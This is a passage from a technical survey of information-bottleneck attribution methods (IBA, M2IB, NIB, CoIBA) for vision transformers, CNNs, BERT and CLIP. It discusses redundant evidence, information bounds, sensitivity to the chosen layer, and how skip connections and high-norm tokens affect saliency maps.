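In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) created this situation artificially. They started with an image of random noise and optimised two patches so that each alone gave a class the same score as both together. They then measured the correlation between the credit a method gave to one patch and the credit it gave to the other. For IBA it was −0.223, so the method had some tendency to favour one patch at the other's expense. The tendency was much stronger, at −0.680, for Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output. Guided Backpropagation had the highest correlation, 0.703, but this is not evidence that it works well, because it also gave credit to patches that contributed nothing.

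IBA's score is modest enough to be consistent with a mask that sometimes spreads importance across repeated evidence and sometimes concentrates it on one part. Wang and colleagues show an example in which their version for CLIP highlights every occurrence of the same object.

Redundant evidence is common in ordinary photographs too. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divided 5,000 ImageNet images into grids of 7 by 7 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a convolutional network's confidence. About 30% of the images had more than one such set, even when the sets could share at most one patch.

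Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) ran a similar search on vision transformers in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. DeiT-S, a small ViT, averaged 8.95 minimal sets per image and 7.72 patches per set. These sets can overlap heavily, so the figure doesn't mean nine separate objects. The researchers also removed patches from the sets one at a time and counted the smaller subsets that kept at least half the model's confidence on the full image. DeiT-S had about 2,400 such subsets per image and ResNet-50 about 300. Many patches in the transformer seem to add a little support without being indispensable, and IBA's penalty pushes the optimiser to drop such patches.

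Dropping a region from a map can hide important behavior of the network. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) reports three separate regions of one photograph that each led ResNet-50 to output "tennis racket". Two contained part of the racket and gave a confidence of about 0.23. The third, a piece of the player's shorts, gave 0.25. A map that kept only the racket would correctly omit the shorts as unnecessary, but its user would not learn that the network classifies the shorts alone as a tennis racket.

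### What a high score leaves open

A high score means that the fitted mask let a lot of signal through at that position, that the activations there were unusual, or both. It doesn't prove that the region was necessary, as the bright dog shows, and it may not even prove that the region contributed.

To test this, Khakzar and colleagues again optimised two patches on a noise image. The first raised the score of class A, and the second raised the score of class B, with penalty terms to keep it from affecting class A whether or not the first patch was present. A faithful map for class A should therefore give the second patch no credit. Over 1,000 such images, the share of credit given to the second patch was 0.211 for IBA, compared with 0.047 for Extremal Perturbation, 0.135 for Grad-CAM and 0.835 for the plain gradient. The penalties make the patch only approximately irrelevant, but this applies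 equally to every method compared. In ResNet, IBA's figure was about 0.31 at the two earlier layers tested and about 0.2 at the two later ones.

A second test used each method to explain both class A and class B in an image with a single patch that supported A and was irrelevant to B. Ideally the two maps would differ. The correlation between the patch's credit in the two maps was 0.295 for IBA, 0.050 for Grad-CAM and 0.759 for Extremal Perturbation. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that methods based on removing features tend to credit the only predictive feature in the image, even when it predicts another class.

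*TIB* describes a related problem in CLIP, which it calls "forced explanations". A bottleneck map highlights something even when the caption doesn't match the image, because the loss rewards a match for every pair, however unrelated. A bright region is therefore weak evidence if the network's output for that class was low.

### An average and a single image

The unit of the scores, bits, suggests more than IBA measures on one image. Mutual information averages over all the values that a random variable can take. In a single photograph the layer's output R is a fixed set of numbers, and a fixed quantity has no uncertainty to reduce, so its mutual information with anything is zero. The IBA score is one term of the average,

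D(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z))

for the R at hand. When the monkeys' faces in Schulz and colleagues' example reach 3 bits per pixel, the figure measures how far the noisy features there depart from the stand-in distribution, which describes typical images. It does not mean that the network read 3 bits about monkeys from each pixel. Part of the departure may come from lighting or texture that happens to share features with the faces.

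Averaged over many images, the scores give an upper bound on the mutual information between R and Z. But the bound doesn't account for how the mask was chosen, and IBA uses the label to fit each mask. The label can therefore influence Z through the mask as well as through the image, so the data processing inequality no longer guarantees that Z carries at most as much information about the label as R.

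ResNet-50's accuracy jumped with fitted masks, which could mean that the masks leaked the label or that they removed misleading signal. The jump makes it less safe to conclude that the remaining regions contain the evidence just because the label survived masking. At the same β, accuracy fell with the Readout Bottleneck, which computes its mask without the label.

### Narrowing the bottleneck instead of fitting a mask

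Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, criticise IBA and M2IB, the version that Wang and colleagues built for CLIP, for four reasons. The random noise can lead the fit to different local optima in different runs. The result also depends heavily on β. KL divergence is never negative, so no region can receive a score that counts against the label. Finally, the scores measure how much signal remains, and only indirectly how much it helps the prediction.

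The problem with negative evidence seems the most serious, because IBA can give a score of zero to a region that mattered a great deal. Randomness seems less damaging, at least to average performance. Wang and colleagues ran M2IB with ten random seeds and found small standard errors for its average scores, though individual maps could still vary.

The alternative that Zhu and colleagues propose is the Narrowing Information Bottleneck (NIB), which has no mask to fit. A single number λ controls the whole layer:

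z̃ = λz + ε

where z is the layer's output and ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ². If the noise distribution also serves as the stand-in for z̃, the upper bound on the information is the average over inputs of

λ²‖z‖²/(2σ²)

where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared features. The bound is zero at λ = 0 and grows with λ, so moving λ from 1 to 0 closes the bottleneck. Zhu and colleagues then let σ² shrink to zero, which leaves z̃ = λz and removes the randomness.

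Let S(λ) be the cosine similarity between the caption's vector and the image vector that the rest of the network computes from λz. Each feature z̃(i,c), at position i and channel c, changes at the rate z(i,c) as λ grows. By the chain rule,

dS/dλ = Σᵢ Σ꜀ z(i,c) × ∂S/∂z̃(i,c)

Integrating both sides from λ = 0 to λ = 1 gives S(1) − S(0) on the left. On the right, the part that belongs to position i is its attribution:

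A(i) = Σ꜀ z(i,c) ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂z̃(i,c) dλ

The scores of all positions therefore add up to the difference between the fully open and the fully closed network. The method approximates the integral with ten steps. For text, it does the same in the text encoder. Mathematically, the method is integrated gradients, with a hidden layer in place of the input and all zeros as the starting point.

A small example shows how this changes the case of the two dogs. Let the two dogs have strengths d₁ and d₂, let a cat have strength c, and let the network compute

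S = min(1, d₁ + d₂) − 0.3c

with all three strengths equal to 1. As λ rises from 0, both dogs raise the score until λ = 0.5, where the first term reaches its maximum. After that, neither adds anything. Each dog receives 0.5 and the cat −0.3, which add up to S = 0.7. Removing one dog would leave S unchanged, so neither is necessary, yet both get credit. The cat, which IBA would leave dark, now has a negative score.

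NIB takes the noise variance σ² to zero, which removes the limit on information that made the method a bottleneck. As σ² approaches zero, the bound λ²‖z‖²/(2σ²) goes to infinity for every λ above zero. Without noise, anyone who knows λ can recover z exactly by dividing by it, so a nearly closed bottleneck carries as much information as an open one. Zhu and colleagues state that the ordering of the bounds survives the limit, but both bounds become infinite. NIB's scores are shares of a change in cosine similarity, so they are not in bits. A score of zero no longer guarantees that a region is unnecessary, because positive and negative effects along the path may have cancelled. Because the scores are complete and linear, the impossibility theorem for feature attribution becomes relevant again.

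In vision transformers, layer normalisation at the start of the next block undoes most of the scaling, so that block's attention receives almost the same input at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1. A patch's direct contribution to the class token through that attention changes only when λ is very close to zero, and ten steps can easily miss the change. Most of the credit then has to come through the skip connections, where the scaling does take effect.

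Zhu and colleagues tested NIB on CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, using the ninth layer. For the image tests, they multiplied each image by its map and measured its similarity to the caption again. Confidence drop is the average fall in similarity, counting rises as zero, and confidence increase is the percentage of pairs whose similarity rose. For the text tests, they kept the highest-scoring tokens. In an appendix, they repeated the tests for M2IB at many values of β.

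| Dataset and method | Image drop ↓ | Image increase ↑ | Text drop ↓ | Text increase ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, M2IB, β = 0.1 | 1.124 | 38.4 | 1.706 | 37.4 |
| Conceptual Captions, M2IB, β = 0.01 | 0.874 | 38.7 | 0.978 | 44.0 |
| Conceptual Captions, NIB | 0.944 | 42.5 | 0.271 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet, M2IB, β = 0.1 | 1.203 | 49.8 | 2.539 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet, M2IB, β = 0.01 | 0.835 | 52.6 | 1.190 | 41.7 |
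| ImageNet, NIB | 0.901 | 53.1 | 0.419 | 56.1 |
| Flickr8k, M2IB, β = 0.1 | 1.473 | 28.1 | 2.078 | 34.7 |
| Flickr8k, M2IB, β = 0.01 | 1.254 | 27.3 | 1.179 | 47.6 |
| Flickr8k, NIB | 1.450 | 28.1 | 0.456 | 55.3 |

*Selected results from Zhu and colleagues. Arrows show the better direction.*

M2IB's results in the main comparison are close to its results at β = 0.1, where NIB matches or beats it on every measure. But at β = 0.01, M2IB has a lower image confidence drop than NIB on all three datasets. The table supports the complaint that M2IB's results depend on β, but it also suggests that a poor choice of β accounts for part of NIB's lead on images. NIB's lead on text is much larger and remains on most measures when β changes.

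More steps approximate the integral better, so they should improve the maps if the formula is right and the test is sound. But on Conceptual Captions, the text confidence drop worsened from 0.207 with three steps to 0.470 with twenty, and on Flickr8k it more than doubled. The image results hardly changed. Either the exact integral is not the best explanation for text, or the test measures something other than the quality of the explanation.

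*TIB*, a later paper that proposes a competing method, reports a less clear advantage for NIB over M2IB. On a sample of 5,000 web images with captions, NIB did slightly better on both image measures, but its text confidence drop was worse, at 1.13 against 0.90 for M2IB. On RefCOCO, where captions refer to particular objects, the overlap between the map and the object was 11.96% for NIB and 14.20% for M2IB. Both figures had a standard deviation of about 2 points across five seeds, so the gap is uncertain.

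NIB removes the noise and β but still requires choosing a layer. On ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues found that applying it at the ninth layer instead of the third raised the image confidence drop from 0.689 to 0.901 and lowered the text confidence drop from 2.373 to 0.419. They chose the ninth layer for both image and text, although the image maps scored better at the third (a lower drop is better).

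## How the map changes with the chosen layer

### Maps from different depths of a vision transformer

ViT-B/16 has the same 14 by 14 grid after every block, so a user can run IBA at each depth and compare the maps directly. Hong and colleagues did this. For one photograph, the map from block 2 highlights a barrel, the map from block 5 the tops of the wheels, and the map from block 8 the bottoms of the wheels. For another, the early maps highlight a person holding a racket, and the later ones focus increasingly on the racket. Within each example, only the layer where IBA adds noise differs between maps.

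The structural similarity between maps from different layers also fell as the layers got further apart. Random noise makes even two runs at the same layer differ slightly, but those differences would not grow with the distance between layers, so depth itself must account for much of the disagreement.

Hong and colleagues compared the layers' maps using the insertion and deletion tests and found that no layer scored best for most images. Each layer's map scored best on a roughly equal share of them. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in order of their scores, highest first, while deletion blacks them out in the same order. With a good map, the class probability rises quickly under insertion and falls quickly under deletion.

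Counting how often each layer scores best doesn't show how much a user loses by always using the same layer. If neighbouring layers give nearly identical maps, tiny differences in score decide which one is best for each image, so the counts can be spread evenly even when any of these layers would work about equally well. The average gap in score between each image's best layer and one fixed layer would be more informative.

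Some of the disagreement may also come from β. Hong and colleagues note that the amount of information varies between layers, so balancing the compression would require a separate β for each layer. A sweep with a single β compresses some layers more than others. Maps from two layers can then differ because one kept fewer regions, even if the network relies on the same evidence at both layers.

### The sweep in BERT

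Jiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on BERT, using 1,000 film reviews from IMDB. They placed the bottleneck after each of the 12 layers in turn, deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured how fast the probability of the correct class fell. The probability fell fastest with the maps from layers 8 and 9, followed by layer 1. Among the remaining layers, earlier ones generally produced a faster fall than later ones.

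They think the map after layer 1 probably captures the sentiment of individual words, because the tokens are still distinct there. For layers 8 and 9, they cite earlier work that stopped BERT partway and took its answer from an intermediate layer. Stopping at layer 8 or 9 gave results not much worse than running the whole network, which suggests to them that these layers encode a lot of information.

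The second explanation needs some care because, by the data processing inequality, the full set of tokens after layer 8 can't carry more information about the label than the full set after layer 5. The label can still become easier for a simple classifier to extract with depth, and early stopping tests this. But the label should be at least as easy to extract after layers 10 to 12, and those layers gave worse maps. Perhaps the class token has by then collected most of what the classifier needs, so the individual words matter less.

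In Jiang and colleagues' examples, the scores vary less from layer to layer than they do for the photographs of the barrel and the racket. In a positive review, "liked" and "intrigued" have the highest scores at most layers. In a pair of contradictory sentences, "never" stands out from about layer 7 on.

The success of layer 1 may not carry over to images. A word such as "liked" indicates a review's sentiment on its own, but a 16-by-16-pixel patch rarely indicates a photograph's class until attention has combined it with other patches.

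### Early and late layers in convolutional networks

In convolutional networks, early layers produce clearly worse maps. Zhang and colleagues applied IBA to a photograph of a broom, moving the bottleneck step by step from a middle layer of VGG-16 to the first layer. At the middle layer, the map assigns some information to a trash can and to the area around the objects. As the bottleneck moves towards the input, the scores spread more evenly over the picture, and the broom, the relevant object, fades.

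They attribute this to the stand-in distribution, which treats every feature as an independent Gaussian. This approximation is reasonable in deep layers but poor near the input, where neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. Suppose that 16 neighbouring activations are Gaussian and always equal to one another, roughly as in a patch of clear sky, and that λ is 0.5 for all of them. Together, their noisy copies carry ½ ln 17 = 1.4 nats of information about their shared value. The bound adds up 16 terms of 0.44 nats each, giving 7.1 nats, which is five times too high. The penalty for keeping these activations is therefore also five times too strong, and the optimiser may replace them with noise even if the network's output depends on them.

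Late layers avoid most of this overestimate, but their grids are coarse. In a network that ends with a 7 by 7 grid, each score covers 32 by 32 pixels of a standard image, and interpolation can't restore the missing detail. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the more accurate information estimates of late layers and the finer spatial detail of early ones, which they try to avoid by moving the bottleneck to the input pixels.

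Choosing a late layer does not blur the map in a vision transformer, because each score in ViT-B/16 covers one patch of 16 by 16 pixels at every depth. However, a token in a late layer may no longer represent its own patch. The overestimate probably also occurs in early blocks of a ViT, where the independence assumption should be poor because the first patch tokens are linear functions of pixel values that tend to vary together, and neighbouring patches of sky or wall look alike.

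It is unclear how much this harms the maps. In BERT, earlier layers mostly gave better maps, so any overestimate at those layers was not serious enough to ruin the maps.

### One layer in each encoder of CLIP

The multi-modal information bottleneck (M2IB), the version of IBA that Wang and colleagues built for CLIP, shows how layer, β and noise interact. For the image, it maximises

I(Z_image; E_text) − β I(Z_image; X_image)

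where X_image is the image, Z_image is the noisy signal at the chosen layer of the image encoder, and E_text is the vector that CLIP computes for the caption. The caption's vector takes the place of the label. For the text, the objective is the same with the two roles exchanged. Each encoder has its own layer, β and noise variance, and the method fits the two masks separately.

The first term again needs a variational bound. Let g(z) be the vector that the rest of the image encoder computes from the noisy signal z. Wang and colleagues replace the unknown distribution of the caption's vector e given z with a Gaussian centred on g(z), with variance 1 in every direction. Its log-density is a constant minus ½‖e − g(z)‖². Both vectors have length 1, so the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(e, g(z)), and the log-density is a constant plus the cosine similarity. This is why M2IB's loss rewards similarity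 between the caption and the noisy image.

In the second term, the stand-in is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, but the user can choose the noise variance σ². The cost of one feature with activation R is then

−ln[σ(1 − λ)] + ½[σ²(1 − λ)² + λ²R²] − ½

If σ² = 1, the information penalty for a fully blocked feature is zero, as in IBA. If σ² = 0.01, the penalty is 1.8 nats, although no signal gets through. This adds almost the same amount to every token's score, so the ranking hardly changes, but a token that passes no information no longer scores zero bits.

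Wang and colleagues tested M2IB on captioned web images from the Conceptual Captions dataset and on chest X-rays with radiologists' findings. For the X-rays, they used a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology data, and boxes from the dataset mark the region each finding describes. The overlap score is the area shared by the box and the highlighted part of the map, divided by the total area the two cover together. In a second test, ROAR+, they replaced the highest-scoring parts of the inputs with uninformative values, fine-tuned CLIP on the result and measured how much its loss on intact data rose. A larger rise suggests that the map had highlighted useful features.

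| Test | Gradient | Kernel SHAP | RISE | Chefer and colleagues | M2IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, overlap with boxes | 21.60 | 7.77 | 10.97 | 21.65 | 22.59 |
| X-rays, ROAR+ | 25.46 | 12.67 | 16.79 | 24.42 | 38.70 |
| X-ray texts, confidence increase | 18.88 | 34.12 | 57.20 | 28.08 | 35.48 |
| Web images, ROAR+ | 6.88 | 1.56 | 3.15 | 7.66 | 10.59 |
| Web images, confidence increase | 22.95 | 25.18 | 35.72 | 37.41 | 41.55 |
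| Web captions, confidence increase | 38.96 | 46.87 | 38.31 | 38.42 | 38.55 |

*Selected results from Wang and colleagues, in percent. Higher is better.*

On the X-rays, M2IB, which uses a bottleneck at one layer, did at least as well as the method of Chefer and colleagues, which accumulates relevance through all the attention layers. M2IB's overlap with the boxes was 22.59%, against 21.65% for the many-layer method. The standard errors were 0.14 and 0.25 points, so the lead is probably real, but it is small. The plain gradient reached 21.60%, nearly the same as the many-layer method.

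M2IB did worse than the masking methods on some of the text tests. Wang and colleagues explain that captions are short enough for those methods to try many of the possible masks. But trying so many masks takes much longer. RISE needed about 2,300 passes through the network and 7.8 seconds for one image-caption pair, while M2IB needed 100 passes and 1.2 seconds.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that M2IB is sensitive to its settings. It sometimes highlights only part of an object, such as a bridge, and a smaller β enlarges the highlighted area. They searched over layers 7, 8 and 9 (counting from 0), three values of β and three noise variances, and compared the combinations by ROAR+ score.

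| Layer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10.13 | 8.00 | 7.12 |
| 8 | 12.08 | 10.33 | 10.05 |
| 9 | 7.75 | 12.72 | 8.88 |

*ROAR+ scores for web images at σ² = 1, from Wang and colleagues. Higher is better.*

The ranking of the three layers changes with β, so no layer is best in general. Layer 9 is the worst at β = 1 and the best at β = 0.1. The noise variance also affects the score. At layer 9 and β = 1, lowering σ² from 1 to 0.1 raised the score to 9.44, and lowering σ² to 0.01 reduced the score to 5.63. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so differences of about a point mean little, but the gap between 7.75 and 12.72 is probably too large to be due to chance.

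The search also left out the first seven layers. Wang and colleagues argue that an early bottleneck interferes before the network has formed informative features, and that a very late one has little effect. This may be right, but layer 1 did well in BERT, so early layers are worth testing too, at least in CLIP's text encoder. *Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution with Cross-Attention Guidance* (Bourigault, Bourigault and Mandic) adds an attention step that lets each encoder's bottleneck draw on the other. Its best layers were in line with M2IB's.

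Bourigault and colleagues report an overlap of 25.21% on the X-rays for their method and 23.04% for M2IB. The M2IB score is weak evidence of a successful replication, even though it is close to the one Wang and colleagues report. On every measure where higher is better, Bourigault and colleagues' scores for all six earlier methods are between 1% and 3% above those of Wang and colleagues. New random samples would rarely give such uniform differences, especially on tests with large standard errors.

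Because M2IB doesn't use labels, it also depends on the caption. In the RefCOCO test in *TIB*, M2IB's overlap fell from 14.20% with matching captions to 8.73% with one kind of deliberately mismatched caption. The TIB method predicts how reliable each image-caption pair is and reduces the caption's influence when reliability is low. Its overlap was 16.26% with matching captions and 11.83% with the mismatched ones.

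### Choosing a layer

A user can start choosing a layer by considering what the method assumes. Schulz and colleagues wanted a layer that "still contains local information" and a grid fine enough to avoid blur. They seem to have chosen the layer on these grounds, since their list of search ranges covers β, the learning rate, the number of steps and the blur, but no alternative layers for the Per-Sample version. In a ViT, the user can check whether the patch tokens at a given depth still resemble their patches, whether the network still predicts the class with noise added, and whether repeated runs give similar maps. These checks can rule out some layers, but several will probably pass, and their maps may still disagree.

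If a user runs IBA at all 12 layers and keeps the map with the best insertion and deletion scores, those scores are no longer independent evidence that the map is faithful, because the user selected the map for them. Suppose that all 12 maps are equally faithful and that their scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will on average be about 3.3 points above the mean, even though the selected map is no more faithful than the others.

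Choosing one layer for all images, using a separate set of images, removes most of this effect. Wang and colleagues tuned M2IB this way, on 500 pairs from each dataset that were not among the test pairs. But they tuned it for ROAR+ and then used ROAR+ as one of their tests. On the X-rays, M2IB beat the next best method by 52% on ROAR+ but by only 4% on overlap with the boxes, which they had not used for tuning. The overlap result is the fairer test, though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

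The BERT results raise a similar concern. Jiang and colleagues used layer 9 for their main test on IMDB, after a sweep that scored that layer on reviews from the IMDB test set. If the sweep guided their choice, IBA's large lead on IMDB is partly due to choosing the layer on test data. In that case, its lead on MNLI, also at layer 9, is better evidence, provided they did not run a similar sweep there.

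Using separate images doesn't help if the test for choosing the layer is flawed. Schulz and colleagues point out that networks are sensitive to subtle changes, so removing a tile can disrupt the output even if the tile contains nothing meaningful. Choosing the layer by deletion score would favour maps that highlight such tiles. Choosing by appearance is also unreliable, because a user who expects the locomotive to be bright will reject the layer whose map highlights the tracks, even if the network relies on them.

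The safest procedure is probably to fix the layer and β in advance, evaluate them with a test that had no role in the choice, and show maps from a few other depths alongside the main one. If a region stays bright at every depth, its high score at least doesn't depend on the choice of layer.

CoIBA replaces the single layer with a range of layers, and the user has to choose where it starts and ends. Hong and colleagues use layers 4 to 12 in base-size models and 8 to 24 in large ones. They chose these ranges by insertion and deletion scores, which they also use in their main comparison with other methods. Using one range for every model of a given size limits how much the ranges can overfit. For a standard ViT-B, starting at layer 2 gave slightly better scores on some groups of images, but they kept layer 4 because it worked better for DeiT and for the ViT trained with CLIP.

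## In what sense one layer misses evidence

Hong and colleagues justify using several layers by arguing that a map from one layer "neglects evidence of the decision-making process distributed across layers". If the bottleneck covers every token, the neglected evidence can't be information that bypasses it. When IBA adds noise to all 197 tokens between two blocks, including the part that the skip connections carry forward, the later blocks receive information about the image only through those noisy tokens.

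Write X for the image, Z for the noisy tokens and S for the class scores. Since S depends on X only through Z, the data processing inequality gives

I(X;S) ≤ I(X;Z)

This is equally true after block 2 and after block 8. No evidence bypasses the first bottleneck, so none reaches a second bottleneck by another route.

The objection is correct only if the noise covers the class token as well as the 196 patch tokens. Otherwise, the class token carries evidence from earlier blocks to the classifier without noise, and the measured bits don't include that evidence. This matters for CoIBA too, because its mask has one value per patch.

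How much evidence leaks this way depends on how early the class token collects it. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) ran a ViT without the class token in layers 1 to 11, so the patches attended only to one another in those layers. Individual patches still gave the right class for 75.75% of the validation images on average. The patch tokens can therefore carry most of the class evidence to the last layer on their own, though a network that has its class token from the start may still use that token before the last layer.

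### Evidence that has moved to another token

A complete cut guarantees only that the evidence is somewhere among the tokens. If attention has already moved the evidence out of its own patch's token, the map shows it in the wrong place or not at all. *SAP-ViT* (2026) makes this point about the last layer of a ViT, where an influential token's position may not match the part of the image its contents came from.

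Researchers disagree about how much each token continues to represent its original patch. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared tokens in the higher layers of a ViT with the input patches. Tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, while tokens from the edge were similar to edge patches in general. Classifiers trained on single patch tokens did poorly, probably because each token still described mainly its own region.

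Results differ for newer models. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single patch tokens from the output of several models. One classifier predicted the token's position in the grid, and another predicted the class of the whole image. They tested ordinary tokens separately from "high-norm" tokens, the 2% with the longest vectors.

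| Model | Position, ordinary | Position, high-norm | Class, ordinary | Class, high-norm | Class, class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 | 19.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 74.8 |
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 | 7.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 | 81.6 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 | 8.2 | 59.2 | 69.5 | 75.8 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 | 7.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 | 81.1 |

*Percentage of correct predictions from a single token, from Baxevanakis and colleagues.*

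In DeiT3-M, a ViT trained on labelled images, one randomly chosen ordinary token is enough to classify 69% of the images, so by the output almost every position contains evidence about the whole picture. The position of a token is much harder to recover. In OpenCLIP-B, an open version of CLIP, the predicted position is off by 3.87 patches on average, compared with 5.35 for always guessing the centre. The DINOv2 models, which learn without labels, are much better at preserving position. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to the fact that these models are trained partly to predict the content of hidden patches.

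These figures come from the end of the network, whereas IBA usually works in the middle, where tokens have mixed less. A token might also lose information about its position and still contain the colours and shapes of its patch. The safest conclusion is that the link between token and patch varies greatly between models, so a user can't assume that the link found in one ViT holds in another.

The high-norm tokens are a more specific problem. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports them in a 40-layer DINOv2 model, where 2.37% of tokens had a norm above 150 and most of the others were below 100. Their norms separated from the rest around layer 15. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in a uniform background, and held little information about their own patch but a lot about the whole image. A classifier given one high-norm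 token identified aircraft types with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% when given an ordinary token.

Darcet and colleagues think that the network learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their tokens as storage. When they trained models with a few extra empty tokens, called registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. In DINOv2 they saw high-norm tokens only in the three largest sizes, but in OpenCLIP and DeiT3 they saw them at base size too. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in even smaller models.

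In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the high norms appear after the feed-forward step of layer 6. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced them to fewer than ten neurons. By changing where these neurons were active, they could move the high-norm tokens anywhere in the image, or into an extra token outside it. When they used the extra token, the model's accuracy on ImageNet without further training stayed at 71.3%. When they switched the neurons off, accuracy fell by about 20%. The network therefore needs the storage that high-norm tokens provide, but that storage can be at any position.

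Suppose a photograph of a dog has such a token in the sky, and a user places an IBA bottleneck after layer 6. The token's activations are far from their usual values, so keeping it adds a large information penalty. At λ = 0.5, the penalty is 12.8 nats for a feature ten standard deviations above its mean, compared with 0.82 nats at two standard deviations. If the prediction depends on the information stored in the token, the fit may keep it anyway, and the map will show a bright spot in an empty sky. The score would correctly reflect the token's importance but wrongly suggest that the sky is evidence for the dog. Adding bottlenecks at later layers wouldn't correct this, because the same token would still be there, but moving the bottleneck to an earlier layer might.

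A user could try to check what a patch token contains by applying the model's final classifier to it. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested whether this gives higher scores for the correct class on the object than on the background. Near the end of ViT-B/16 it did so for 98.4% of images, but the figure was 1.4% in DeiT-S and 2.0% in CLIP-B/16, where similarity to a caption replaces the class score. DeiT-S and CLIP-B/16 classify well, yet their background tokens usually match the object's class better than the object's own tokens do.

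Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a network's answers do not determine which pattern it has. Their toy transformer has one attention block and a number α that scales what attention adds to each token. For every α above 0 and every α of −1 or below, they can choose weights that produce exactly the same class scores. On average, the object's token scores higher than the background when α is positive and lower when α is −1 or less.

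This result makes decoding a poor way to check whether a token still represents its patch. It is not direct evidence against IBA's maps, because IBA does not decode tokens. In the toy transformer, the decoded patch tokens come after the only attention step and can't affect the class, so a bottleneck there would correctly mark all of them as unnecessary.

### Noise that the skip connection avoids

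The complete-cut objection depends on noise reaching the whole token. Some methods instead add noise inside a block, for example to the attention step's input, and the skip connection then carries a clean copy of the token around the noise. Hong and colleagues got CoIBA's best scores by placing the noise at the self-attention step, so the exact position matters in practice.

Suppose a vision transformer has two blocks and one patch, with no normalisation or feed-forward steps. The patch token is a single number s, and the class token starts at 0. In each block, attention adds the value of the patch token to the class token and leaves the patch token unchanged. Without noise, the class token is s after block 1 and 2s after block 2.

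Suppose we now replace the input to attention in block 1 with noise ε. The class token becomes ε because attention has no other input. The patch token is still s because the skip connection preserves it. In block 2, attention adds the clean patch token to the class token, which becomes s + ε. The mask is at λ = 0, so the bottleneck assigns the patch zero bits, even though s has reached the classifier.

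If the classifier returns "dog" whenever the class token is above 1, then with s equal to 2 and noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it still returns "dog" 84% of the time. If s varies between images as a Gaussian with the same standard deviation as the noise, the class token carries half a bit of information about s.

The result depends on where the noise goes:

| Where noise replaces the signal | Class token after block 2 |
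|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2s |
| Input to attention, block 1 only | s + ε |
| Input to attention, blocks 1 and 2 | ε₁ + ε₂ |
| Attention's output for the patch token, blocks 1 and 2 | 2s + ε₁ |
| Whole patch token, before block 1 | 2ε |
| Whole patch token, after block 1 | s + ε |
| Whole patch token and class token, after block 1 | ε₁ + ε₂ |

*The two-block example. Each ε is noise and carries nothing about the image.*

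When noise is added at the input to attention, a single layer literally misses evidence that noise in both blocks removes. This is the clearest case for using several layers, but the range must include every block in which the class token can attend to the patch. If the noise starts at block 4, the class token keeps whatever information it took from the patch in blocks 1 to 3.

Noise on attention's output for the patch token is much weaker. It changes only what attention adds to the patch token, so the skip connection still carries s, and the class token receives it in both blocks. Adding this noise at more layers doesn't help, because s bypasses it through the skip connection at each one.

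Adding noise to the whole patch token before block 1 intercepts every path from that patch to the output, because the class token contains no image information yet. Adding the same noise after block 1 leaves s + ε, the same result as adding it at the input to attention, except that the clean copy of s comes through the class token instead of the skip connection. Adding noise to the class token as well blocks that path, so one layer is then enough.

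Real blocks process many patches, and their normalisation and feed-forward steps change the values, but neither step stops information from passing through the skip connection. Before accepting a zero score as proof that a patch is unnecessary, a user therefore needs to know which paths the noise covers, which matters more than the number of layers.

### Several sufficient sets of tokens

A bottleneck that all information must pass through can still produce a map that omits real evidence. In an image with two dogs, for example, the fit may drop one of them. A fit at another layer may drop the other dog, and the two maps then disagree even though no information bypassed either bottleneck.

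Attention makes this more likely in deeper layers. Once attention has copied the appearance of a wheel from token 57 into token 58, the fit can keep either copy. A small difference in the loss or the random noise may determine which one it keeps, so the bright spot can move from the top of the wheel to the bottom even when the network relies on the same evidence.

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, avoid this competition by testing patches one at a time. They run the network on a blank image, insert one patch's activations from the real photograph over a range of layers, and record the class score. Two patches with the same evidence both get credit, because neither has to add anything the other lacks. On CLIP-L/14, inserting a single token gave the worst maps of the four versions they compared, and inserting the surrounding tokens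 too gave better ones. This fits the idea that neighbouring tokens share evidence, though inserting more tokens also gives the network more information from the photograph.

Attention heads can also be redundant, at least in language models. Nam et al., in *Causal Head Gating*, found several small sets of heads in the Llama 3 models that were each sufficient for the same task. No comparable result exists for the heads of a ViT classifier.

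To find out whether separate layers add anything, Hong and colleagues ran IBA at each of several layers and combined the maps. The combined maps had better insertion and deletion scores than maps from one layer, but only for images that the model classified with high confidence.

This result supports combining maps, but it doesn't show that they must come from different layers. Several fits at one layer, each with different noise, could also keep different sufficient sets, and averaging them would remove some of the randomness. A fair test would compare twelve fits at one layer with one fit at each of twelve layers. If the scores were about equal, most of the gain would come from repetition, but if the twelve layers scored higher, using different layers would also be helping.

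### Different tests at different depths

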